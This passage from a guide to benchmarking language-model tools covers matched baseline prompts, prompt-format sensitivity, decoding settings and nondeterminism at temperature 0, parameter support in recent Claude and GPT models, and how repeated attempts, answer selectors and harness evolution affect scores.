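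Good prompts also go out of date, so the evaluator can't assume that a prompt that worked well for last year's baseline will work well for this year's. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before it answers. It scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt, and adding five examples to the prompt lowered its score.

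Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) applied equal tuning in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They compared seven medical language models with the general models that had been trained further on medical text to make them. For each medical and general model separately, they tested 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples on practice questions and kept the best. With three examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%. The other 49.8% were statistical ties.

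They then chose the prompt for the medical model only and used it for both models in the pair. In tests without worked examples, the medical models' win rate rose from 9.4% to 70.5%. This often-quoted jump reflects a change in scoring as well as in prompts, because the higher figure counts every lead as a win, however small. Their detailed results allow a fairer comparison, using the same significance test for both prompt choices. The table shows the share of 13 question sets on which each medical model beat its general counterpart, for the six models with both figures.

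| Medical model | Separate prompt for each model | Medical model's prompt for both |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 7.7% | 23.1% |
| Meditron-70B | 0% | 23.1% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0% | 69.2% |
| Meditron-7B | 0% | 76.9% |
| BioMistral-7B | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | 0% | 0% |

Across all six models, the medical models won 5 of 78 comparisons when each model had its own prompt, and 29 of 78 when both models in a comparison used the medical model's prompt. Changing the prompts alone made the medical models look several times more successful. The change can also have the opposite effect. With three examples in the prompt, BioMistral beat its general counterpart on 46.2% of question sets when each had its own prompt, and on none when both used BioMistral's.

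An extended study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, covers ten medical language models and adds questions about real clinical notes. On those questions, again with three examples, the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons and lost 56.7%. The study also found that, of the nine papers that had introduced the medical models, two had partly allowed for the effect of the prompt and none had done so fully. Medical training did bring a small benefit after further training on each task, with the medical language models averaging 1.6 points higher accuracy on medical knowledge questions.

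### Under-prompted baselines since 2025

Newer research has the same problem. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for certain outputs. Each paper compared a model before and after this training. Most reported a score for the original model that was well below the one in its developer's release or in a standardised evaluation. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when it was tested properly.

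The most surprising of these papers reported that a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points from random rewards, which carry no information about the right answer. The paper gave the model a starting score of about 49% on a set of 500 problems, but the same model had scored about 64% in a standardised evaluation. Compared with that higher score, the gain is only roughly six points. Chandak and colleagues list the likely causes of such low starting scores: the wrong prompt format, poor reading of the answers, unsuitable temperature, a short output limit and a lack of examples. If they are right, much of the training may only have taught the model to cope with the test's format, which a better prompt could have achieved without any training.

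The comparison is not conclusive, because Chandak and colleagues compared published scores without rerunning the models. A better test set-up might have raised the trained models' scores too. Settling the question would require testing both versions of each model under the same good conditions.

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, reran six models on seven benchmarks under five ways of prompting, including the standard prompt of HELM, a widely used evaluation framework. The average score was 60.5% with HELM's prompt and 66.2% with a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step. Two automatic optimisers, which search for better instructions or examples on practice questions, averaged 66.3%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the simple instruction to reason step by step.

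Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some models far more than others. When Aali and colleagues added this instruction to the standard prompt on MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 21.0% to 35.3%, while o3 Mini's rose only from 34.0% to 34.2%. OpenAI had already trained o3 Mini to reason before answering, so the instruction had little to add. A specialised tool that makes its model reason would have shown a similar 14-point advantage over Claude with the standard prompt, and adding one line to the baseline's prompt would have removed that advantage.

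Tuning each model's prompt can also reorder a whole ranking. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) ranked five models from 2024 on eight datasets, three public and five from the software company SAP. They ranked the models once with a standard prompt and again after an optimiser had adjusted the instructions for each model. The average Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.23, where 1 means the same order, 0 means unrelated orders and −1 means the reverse order. Five models form ten pairs, so about six pairs kept their order, compared with the five expected by chance.

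That figure probably overstates the effect of prompts. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimisation once, and models with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance. Tau was −0.11 on OpenbookQA, for instance, where the models were already very good and tuning brought little benefit. The study also left out reasoning models, which gained least in Aali and colleagues' results.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) includes more recent models and reports 141 optimisation runs on chess puzzles with eight models. Optimisation again changed the ranking, and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook two models that had started ahead of it. But no optimiser raised GPT-5.6's average score, and two returned the original prompt because they found none that did better on the practice puzzles. An evaluator who gives a strong model the same tuning effort as the tool may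 find that the model's first prompt was good enough. That result is worth publishing because it answers the objection that nobody tried to improve the baseline.

### Sensitivity to wording and format

A model computes its probabilities from the exact text of the prompt, so changes that mean nothing to a reader can alter its answer. The formats that Jeong and colleagues searched differed only in such details. One began with "QUESTION –" and put the options in square brackets, separated by semicolons, while another put each option on its own line. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues found that labelling the options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test.

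Hua and colleagues nevertheless argue that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers in two ways. The traditional method for multiple-choice tests compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and ignores what it writes. The other method uses an LLM judge, a second language model that checks whether the written reply matches the correct answer. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, accuracy under the traditional method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with half a point under the judge. The average correlation between the rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models.

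A language model judge is not essential for this. On a mathematics benchmark, a script that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's. The stability depended on scoring rules that accepted right answers in unexpected forms.

Better scoring does not remove all of the sensitivity, though. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to a sample of 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. On GPQA-Diamond the figure was only 52%, so on almost half of these hard science questions the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. Random sampling is an unlikely cause, because the models always chose the most probable next token in this test.

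Average scores can stay stable when a new prompt changes many individual answers, because gains and losses cancel out. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) compared answers before and after prompt optimisation. On a legal test about hearsay evidence, the number of correct answers changed by one, but between 13 and 17 individual outcomes changed, about a third of the test. Some of these changes may be ordinary run-to-run variation. In other cases the total changed much more, by up to 26.3 points on one benchmark with GPT-4.1 Mini.

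An evaluator can address the remaining effect of prompt choice by writing several reasonable prompts before the test, running every system with all of them, and reporting the average and the spread. Suppose a baseline scores 58, 66, 63, 65 and 63% under five prompts and a tool scores 68%. With a single prompt, the tool's lead could be anywhere from two to ten points. Across all five, the average lead is five points, and the baseline's standard deviation is about three. Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave much the same results on ARC-Challenge as more than 100, so a small set may be enough.

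Fixing the prompts in advance matters because an evaluator who has already seen the scores can drop the prompts that work against the result they want. Choosing the baseline's best prompt by its test score is also wrong, since the highest of five scores is partly luck.

Averaging the baseline's score over five ordinary prompts puts it at a disadvantage against a finished tool, because the tool's maker has already picked the best of many prompts to build in. The evaluator should therefore also report the baseline's score under the prompt that did best on practice questions. The evaluator can still test the tool on several wordings of the question, as real users would.

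All of this depends on publishing the prompts in full. Jeong and colleagues tried to recover the original prompts for seven families of medical models and found a complete format for only one. They could not reliably reproduce Meditron's published performance, even with the format from its developers' code.

### A weak prompt rewritten

The dosing question from the first section shows how to turn a weak baseline prompt into a matched one. The weak version is typical of published comparisons that give the baseline little thought:

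> You are a helpful assistant. Answer with a single letter.
>
> [question and options]

The matched version contains what the tool's own prompts and software take for granted about the task:

> The question below asks for the right dose of a drug for an adult patient. Choose the dose that the manufacturer's prescribing information recommends.
>
> If the dose depends on kidney function, use creatinine clearance, estimated with the Cockcroft–Gault formula and the weight given.
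>
> Exactly one option is correct. Always choose one, even if you are unsure.
>
> Work through the problem first. Then end with a line of the form "Answer: X", where X is the letter of your choice.
>
> [question and options]

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Perspective for Adapting Generalist AI to Specialized Medical AI Applications*, describe a similar development for summaries of clinical notes, from a one-line request to a prompt with a task description, examples and an output format. In a matched prompt, each addition also needs a counterpart on the tool's side:

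- **The manufacturer's information.** Hospital guidelines sometimes recommend a different dose from the manufacturer's. The tool searches only the manufacturers' pages, so it never has to guess which authority the answer key follows.
- **The formula.** There are several ways to estimate kidney function, and they can fall on different sides of a threshold. The tool's calculator has the right one built in. The prompt names the formula but does not write it out, because recalling and applying it is the work that the calculator does for the tool. A second version with the formula written out would show how much of the calculator's benefit comes from recall and how much from arithmetic.
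- **The instruction to choose.** A general-purpose model may advise the user to ask a pharmacist, which is sensible in a chat but counts as a wrong answer here. The tool's final check sends back any reply that is not a single letter.
- **Room to reason.** "Answer with a single letter" can stop a model from working out the clearance before it commits itself. The tool's model has several steps in which to do so. A reasoning model may not need this line, and a trial on practice questions will show whether it helps.
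- **The answer line.** The scoring script can find the letter without guessing which part of the reply is the answer.

The baseline's prompt omits the sentence about a helpful assistant because it contains no information about the task. The evaluator should also leave out the tool's instructions to search or use the calculator. This baseline has neither, so those instructions might lead it to write a request that no program will answer. The prompt omits the dosing page and its threshold because the tool has to find them by searching, so only the baseline with the same search should have access to them. If the tool's prompts include worked examples, the baseline should get the same number of examples from the same source.

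Before the test, the evaluator runs the matched prompt on a few dozen practice questions and reads the replies. If the model misinterprets an instruction, the evaluator rewrites that instruction. The evaluator then finalises the prompt before anyone sees a test score. On the question about the 80-year-old woman, the model may still leave out the factor of 0.85 and answer A. That error should count against the baseline, because the prompt specified the formula and the tool's calculator is meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

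## Set and record the decoding settings

After writing the prompts, the evaluator must choose the decoding settings, which control how each model generates its answers. Leaving them at their defaults can give one side more reasoning than the other or cut one side's answers short. Researchers have often set the temperature to 0 for every system, fixed a seed and run the benchmark once. This never made results fully repeatable, and many current models no longer accept those settings.

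### What each setting does

The model's probabilities for the next token start out as scores, one for each token in its vocabulary. The temperature, T, controls how the software turns those scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(scoreᵢ / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(scoreⱼ / T)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39 and 2.72, so the tokens have probabilities of 73% and 27%. At 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the scores to 4 and 2, and the probabilities become 88% and 12%. At 2, the probabilities are closer together, at 62% and 38%. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so the software instead takes the token with the highest score each time, which researchers call greedy decoding.

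Top-p removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to total 100%. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a top-p of 0.9 removes the third and leaves the others at 67% and 33%. Top-k instead keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. The seed is the starting number for the random number generator that makes the draws.

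Reasoning effort controls how much text a reasoning model tends to write before it answers. Vendors offer it as named levels, such as low, medium and high. The output limit is the maximum number of tokens in a response, and at both OpenAI and Anthropic it covers hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer. Anthropic doesn't pass the limit to the model, so the model can't shorten its reasoning to fit. If the limit is too low, the response stops before the answer and the scoring script records an error. Anthropic recommends starting with a limit of 64,000 tokens for its two highest effort levels.

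### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 twice. Each time, 1,004 rounds back to 1,000, so the total stays at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. BF16, a common number format for running language models, is slightly less precise than this.

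Researchers disagree about why the order changes. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to how the graphics processor schedules parallel calculations. Thinking Machines quotes that explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on the same processor gives identical results, even though the calculation is parallel. The company says the order changes because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the software splits up its sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control, so the same request can produce slightly different scores at different times.

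A tiny difference changes the output only when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two runs of the same model produced identical text up to a certain word. In one run, the probabilities for the next word were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". In the other, they were 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have". Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and each run continued from different text. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so there are many points at which its runs can diverge.

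Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature 0. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so responses that differ in wording can still get the same score.

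The company then rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 responses came out identical. The fix made the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 responses took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version. Evaluators can use the fix with open-weight models on their own machines, but can't install it on a commercial vendor's servers.

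### How much scores vary at temperature 0

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five hosted models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at 0, top-p at 1 and a fixed seed. They did this both with and without worked examples in the prompt. On some tasks, a model's best and worst scores differed by 5 to 15 percentage points.

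GPT-4o answered 100 college mathematics questions ten times each, with worked examples, and chose the same option every time on only half of them. The full text of its answer was not identical across all ten runs for any question. Its median score was 69%, but the score is 88% if a question counts as correct when any run got it right, and 44% if all ten runs had to be right. On simple logic puzzles, GPT-4o chose the same option every time on 99.6% of the questions. Longer responses tended to be less stable, which fits the explanation above.

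Atil and colleagues also ran the small Llama-3-8B model on their own processors without the usual speed optimisations, and its output was fully repeatable. A hosted version of the same model gave the same answer in all ten runs on only 22 of the 100 mathematics questions. This suggests that much of the variation comes from the way companies serve their models. The models tested are all old now, so these figures are a poor guide to how much current models vary.

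Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of hardware by running four small open models, two of them reasoning models, with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups. The set-ups combined two types of processor, two numbers of processors and three batch sizes. They tested each set-up in three number formats: BF16, the more precise FP16 and the much more precise FP32. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, on two mathematics tests, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and MATH500 (500 problems).

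| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

A standard deviation of 9.15 points means that the best and worst of the 12 set-ups differed by at least 17 points. The same model's standard deviation on MATH500 was about one point, even though more than 90% of its responses diverged at some stage. The small size of AIME therefore explains much of the difference, because each problem is worth 3.3 points and gains and losses are less likely to cancel out.

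FP32 almost eliminated the variation, but it doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model's parameters in 16 bits and calculates in 32. LayerCast was almost as stable as full FP32 and used 34% less memory. Customers of a commercial service usually can't choose the number format, so this too is an option mainly for people who run their own models.

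### What a fixed seed does

If the seed and the probabilities are exactly the same, the software makes the same random choices and repeats the same answer. This helps with finding bugs and lets someone else check a result, but it doesn't show how the system usually performs. If the baseline gets the dosing question right in 70% of draws, one seed might always give the right answer, B, and another might always give A, so a single seeded run scores the question as either 1 or 0. Running the same seed ten times adds no information, but averaging the scores from ten different seeds reduces the noise from random sampling and gives a rough estimate of the 70%.

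Giving the tool and the baseline the same seed doesn't equalise the effect of chance on their outputs. Their prompts differ, so their token probabilities differ, and the same random number can select different tokens.

Commercial services have offered this limited repeatability without guaranteeing it. OpenAI introduced the seed together with a "system fingerprint", a code that identifies the current model and server configuration. If the seed, the other settings and the fingerprint all match, outputs "will mostly be identical". The server configuration may change a few times a year. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its cloud, warns that a higher output limit generally makes responses less repeatable, even with a seed.

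The seed option may also be disappearing. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reports, in the thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, that OpenAI has marked the seed as outdated in its older interface, Chat Completions, and does not offer it in the newer one, Responses. Anthropic's interface appears to have no seed, since the documentation for its Ruby library doesn't list one among the request parameters.

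### Does temperature 0 measure the same ability?

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, but this doesn't always produce the most probable answer. Suppose a model can begin its work on the dosing question in three ways. The most likely opening, at 40%, always leads to the wrong dose, and the other two, at 30% each, always lead to the right one. With ordinary sampling, the model is right 60% of the time, but at temperature 0 it is always wrong. If the most likely opening led to the right dose and the other two to the wrong one, temperature 0 would raise the model's success rate from 40% to 100%. Greedy decoding can therefore raise or lower a benchmark score, depending on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains.

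Low temperatures have some support for short, factual questions. An older Anthropic API reference recommended values close to 0 for analytical and multiple-choice tasks. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the two models without reasoning had a standard deviation of less than two points under greedy decoding, so a single run gave a fairly stable result. Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA-Diamond, described in the first section, found no statistically significant effect of temperature, though it covered only one model.

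Temperature 0 may not make scores more stable for reasoning models. Yuan and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at a temperature of 0.7, with 16 or 64 draws per AIME problem. In BF16, the standard deviation of the average score across six set-ups was 1.7 points with 16 draws and 0.4 with 64. If the draws were independent, a single sampled run would have a standard deviation of roughly three to seven points. The greedy runs had a standard deviation of nine points, so temperature 0 seems to have made this model no more stable than ordinary sampling. This is a rough calculation from one small model on 30 problems, but Yuan and colleagues also recommend sampling with several runs when resources allow, and FP32 for anyone who relies on a single greedy run.

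A test at temperature 0 may also measure a configuration that nobody uses. If customers use a model at its default temperature, the evaluator should normally test it at that temperature too and repeat the runs.

### Which current models accept these settings

Anthropic's migration guide states that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return an error for any request with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k, so evaluators have to use the defaults. It also says that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), non-default values can also cause an error on the small Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. The notes imply that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them.

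In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that level, so neither setting is available on them. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, so evaluators should send that model a trial request to check whether it accepts them.

| Model | Temperature and top-p | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
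| Claude Fable 5.2 | Default only | Always on |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Default only | Always on |
| Claude Opus 5 | Default only | On by default, can be off at high effort or below |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available | Always on |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Can be off |

An evaluator could still run GPT-6.1 Terra at temperature 0 by switching off its reasoning, but on a task that needs several steps, losing the reasoning would probably affect the score far more than the temperature does. Using an older model only because it accepts the setting would create an outdated baseline, a problem described in an earlier section. Older models may also soon be unavailable, as Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on November 30, 2026.

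An intermediary can also handle the same request differently. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many vendors, ignores temperature for Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Anthropic would return an error. An evaluator could send a temperature of 0 through OpenRouter, see no error and report a setting that never took effect. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter also ignored its standard reasoning-effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models. A study that compared "low" and "high" effort through OpenRouter before that date could have run both with the same effort setting.

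### What to fix and record

Reasoning effort is now usually the most important setting an evaluator can control, and its default varies between models. If a request doesn't specify reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 runs without it, while Claude Opus 5 reasons at high effort. An evaluator who switches from one to the other by changing only the model name also turns reasoning on, so the measured gain will include the effect of both changes. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model defaults to medium effort and tends to reason more per turn than Opus 5 at any given effort level.

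Agent programs have their own defaults. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it raised the default effort in Claude Code to "xhigh", one step below the maximum. An evaluator who uses Claude Code as the plain-agent baseline should set the effort explicitly, or a software update may change the baseline.

The output limit also needs checking after a change of model. Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards may split the same text into up to 35% more tokens than earlier ones, so an old limit may hold about a quarter less text. Reasoning may use up much of that space.

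For every run, the evaluator should save:

- The exact model name, with its date if it has one. Older names such as claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219 included a date. Claude-opus-5 and gpt-6-astra don't, although Anthropic describes its undated name as a fixed model ID and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the undated name as the model's default snapshot.
- The model that actually answered. Developers can have requests that Claude Opus 5 refuses on cybersecurity grounds sent automatically to Claude Opus 4.8. On a security benchmark, some of the answers might then come from the older model.
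- The reasoning effort, the output limit and any sampling settings, even where they are the defaults.
- The reason each response ended. A finished answer, a refusal and a response that hit the output limit need different treatment later.
- The provider that ran the model, plus the system fingerprint if there is one.
- The date and time of the run, and the versions of the tool, the agent program and the software libraries.

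The settings returned in the response are better evidence than those sent in the request, because they can reveal that a setting never reached the model. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), a specification for interfaces to language models, requires every response to include the temperature, top-p and reasoning configuration used to produce it. The evaluator should save the whole response when a provider returns such fields. The number of reasoning tokens is a useful extra check, since two effort levels that use almost the same number may not have been different.

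### Identical settings or each vendor's recommended settings

If the tool and the baseline use the same underlying model, both should normally run with the same settings. In the dosing example, the newer model scored 74% on its own and 78% inside the tool, so the workflow added four points. Suppose both scores were measured at xhigh effort. If the evaluator had instead left the baseline at the default of medium, where it scores 69%, the workflow would appear to add nine points, but five of them would come from a setting that any customer could change.

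Identical settings make less sense for different models. A "high" effort setting means different things at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic has changed how many tokens each level uses between versions. If the models accept a temperature setting, the same value may be close to the recommended one for one model and far from it for another. For a comparison of whole systems, each vendor's recommended settings are usually fairer, because they are closer to what a well-informed customer would use.

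Recommended settings may not give the best results, because a vendor may choose a default to save money or time. Anthropic advises developers to test several effort levels on their own tasks whenever they change models. It also warns that the maximum level can bring diminishing returns and cause overthinking on simpler tasks, so the highest setting may not give the strongest baseline. The evaluator can try each level on practice questions, choose one before the test and report how many tokens the model used. If money allows, running the baseline at two or three levels on the test itself will show how much of the tool's lead depends on this choice.

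### Tools that make many calls

A specialised tool may call its model dozens of times for one question, with different settings for each step. The dosing tool might use low effort to write a search query and high effort to work out the dose. Some of these settings are part of the design. For example, the tool takes a majority vote over three answers, which is useful only if the answers can differ. If an evaluator set the temperature to 0 throughout, the three answers would often be the same and the vote would add little. When the claim is about the whole tool, the evaluator should keep the tool's own settings.

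The tool's settings may not be what its developers think they are. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes how the company's library for building agents treated a temperature of 0 on Claude models as if the developer had left it blank. Claude then ran at its default, near 1.0, with no warning, until Agno fixed the mistake in May 2026. TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions* describes a change in another library, after which a temperature set in the old place in the code has no effect. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, the team behind the coding tool Cursor confirmed that it was still sending a temperature to a model that no longer accepted one, which caused a visible error.

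An evaluator with access to the tool's code should therefore record the requests the tool sends and the responses it receives. A small program placed between the tool and the model provider can save each call, with its model name, effort, output limit and token count. One test question is often enough to show whether any step uses a different model or a much higher effort than the documentation suggests.

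With a closed tool, the evaluator can ask the maker for the model names and effort levels, and should record which settings the maker reported and which were visible on screen. If the maker won't say, the evaluator can run the baseline at its default effort and again at a much higher one. If the tool beats both runs, its lead probably doesn't come entirely from effort. If it beats only the default run, its lead may come entirely from a higher effort setting.

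## Match attempts, compute and feedback, and keep test questions out of tuning

The dosing tool answers each question three times and takes the majority answer. If the plain model answers only once, part of the tool's lead may come from the two extra tries, even when both sides have the same task information and decoding settings. Giving the plain model three tries removes that advantage. The evaluator must also give both sides the same feedback, meaning any signal of whether a try succeeded, and check that nobody tuned the tool on the test questions.

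### What extra attempts are worth

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent try. The chance that three tries all fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 78.4%. For k tries with a success rate of p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is the share of questions with at least one success in k tries, and pass@1 is the average success rate of a single try.

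The formula holds for one question, but applying it to a whole benchmark usually overestimates the score. A model that scores 40% overall might get half of the questions right 80% of the time and the other half never. Three tries would then solve 99.2% of the first half and nothing else, for a pass@3 of 49.6%. The evaluator therefore has to run the extra tries, because the single-try score isn't enough to calculate how much they will add.

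### Who or what picks the answer

A pharmacist needs one dose, so the 78.4% is out of reach unless something can pick out the right answer.

The simplest selector is a vote, which keeps the model's most frequent answer. On a question with two options, voting helps a model that is usually right and harms one that is usually wrong. If there are many possible wrong answers, the model rarely repeats the same one, so voting can help even if the model is right less than half the time. But voting needs a script that can tell which answers match, which is difficult for code because two correct programs seldom have the same text.

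A judge is a model that reads the candidate answers and picks one. It is often the same model that wrote them. Its value depends on how well it recognises a right answer.

A correctness test checks each candidate against something outside the model, for example by running a program on test cases. A test that makes no mistakes selects a right answer whenever any of the tries produces one. The table shows how much three independent tries help with each selector. The judge in this example picks a right answer in 80% of the cases where the candidates include both right and wrong ones.

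| Selector | Model right 40% of the time | Model right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None (one try) | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Vote, two options | 35.2% | 78.4% |
| Judge | 64.0% | 84.7% |
| Correctness test | 78.4% | 97.3% |

A comparison should let systems check their answers with a correctness test only if users will have one too. Programmers often have tests for their code, but a pharmacist has no file of correct doses to check against. A test that exists only in the benchmark gives the systems information about the correct answers that they wouldn't have in real use.

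*What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) shows how much access to an answer key can raise an agent's score. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and labelled claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. One attempt was right 62.2% of the time, a vote over three attempts 63.3%, and a model that read three attempts and wrote a final answer 66.7%. An agent that criticised its own work and tried again, up to seven times, reached 78.4%, but the evaluation script stopped it as soon as its label matched the answer key. Under that rule, up to seven random guesses among the three labels would score 94%. Simhadri warns that the agent would do worse in real use, where it would have no answer key to check against.

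### Plain retries as a baseline

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) made the case for this kind of baseline widely known. It tested coding agents from the GPT-4 era on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, using a version that supplies example tests with each problem. Three published agents used these tests to debug their code, reflect on failures or search through alternative solutions.

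Kapoor and colleagues compared the published agents with much simpler programs. One called the model up to five times, stopping when its code passed the example tests. Another did the same but raised the temperature a little with each try, and a third began with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure. The program with the rising temperature was about as accurate as the best of the published agents, with no significant difference. Two of those agents cost over 50% more than that program, and the third agent cost over 50 times more. The published scores had therefore given no reason to prefer reflection or debugging to plain retries, though these methods might still help on harder tasks.

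### Evolved workflows against repeated attempts

The same question now arises for systems that rewrite their own workflow. In harness evolution, a model attempts a set of tasks, a second agent studies the records and edits the prompts, tools or control steps, and the cycle repeats. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this is better than using the same number of attempts on the tasks themselves.

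The experiments used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method started with the same minimal workflow, a single command-line tool, and was allowed five attempts per task. One method made five independent attempts. Another made them in sequence, giving the model a summary of the previous attempt each time. Harness evolution revised one workflow shared by all the tasks, while a variant called harness scaling revised a separate workflow for each task.

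The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged across the three models. In the first column of scores, the systems had no test cases. With five independent attempts, the model itself chose which one to submit, and the other methods submitted their last attempt. In the other two columns, the systems could use the benchmark's own test cases.

| Method | Without test cases | With test cases, pass@1 | With test cases, pass@5 |
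|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, initial workflow | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts in sequence | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without test cases, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt with the workflow it started from. On GPT-5.4, it lowered the score from 75.3 to 69.7. Five independent attempts did best on average and raised the scores of all three models, although harness scaling did better on Opus (76.0 against 74.7).

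With test cases, five independent attempts score 82.0 in both columns because the tests had already picked the answer that counts as pass@1, so this is really a best-of-five score. It is 12 points above harness evolution's 69.7, but that compares five tries and a correctness test with one try. If both sides get credit for any success in five, the lead falls to 3 points, and attempts in sequence lead harness evolution by 8. Evolution still did no better than simple methods, but the margin is much smaller than in the pass@1 column.

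How the final answer was chosen mattered more than most of the differences between methods. Making five independent attempts instead of one added about 4 points when the model chose among its own attempts, and about 14 points when the test cases were used to choose.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether an evolved workflow helps with new tasks. They evolved it on 45 tasks, used another 10 to choose the best version, and kept 34 for the final test. The average score on those 34 was 63.2 both before and after evolution. Opus gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. The results show no sign of a large benefit, but the experiment could have missed a modest one because, with so few test tasks, each is worth nearly 3 points.

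Doubling the budget to ten attempts, tested only with Opus, did not change the results much. With test cases, harness scaling solved 94.4% of tasks in at least one of ten attempts, and sequential attempts solved 93.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to run-to-run variation.

Rewriting the workflow did raise scores on long games, where the agent has to work out unfamiliar rules as it plays. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that scores players on how few actions they need compared with humans, Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed workflow and 77.5 when it could rewrite its workflow during the game. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1 to 38.2. Keeping notes accounted for 16 of the 34 points Opus gained, and writing its own tools and skills accounted for the rest. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra with notes alone cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. After it wrote tools for comparing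 symbols on the screen, it cleared all six in 256.

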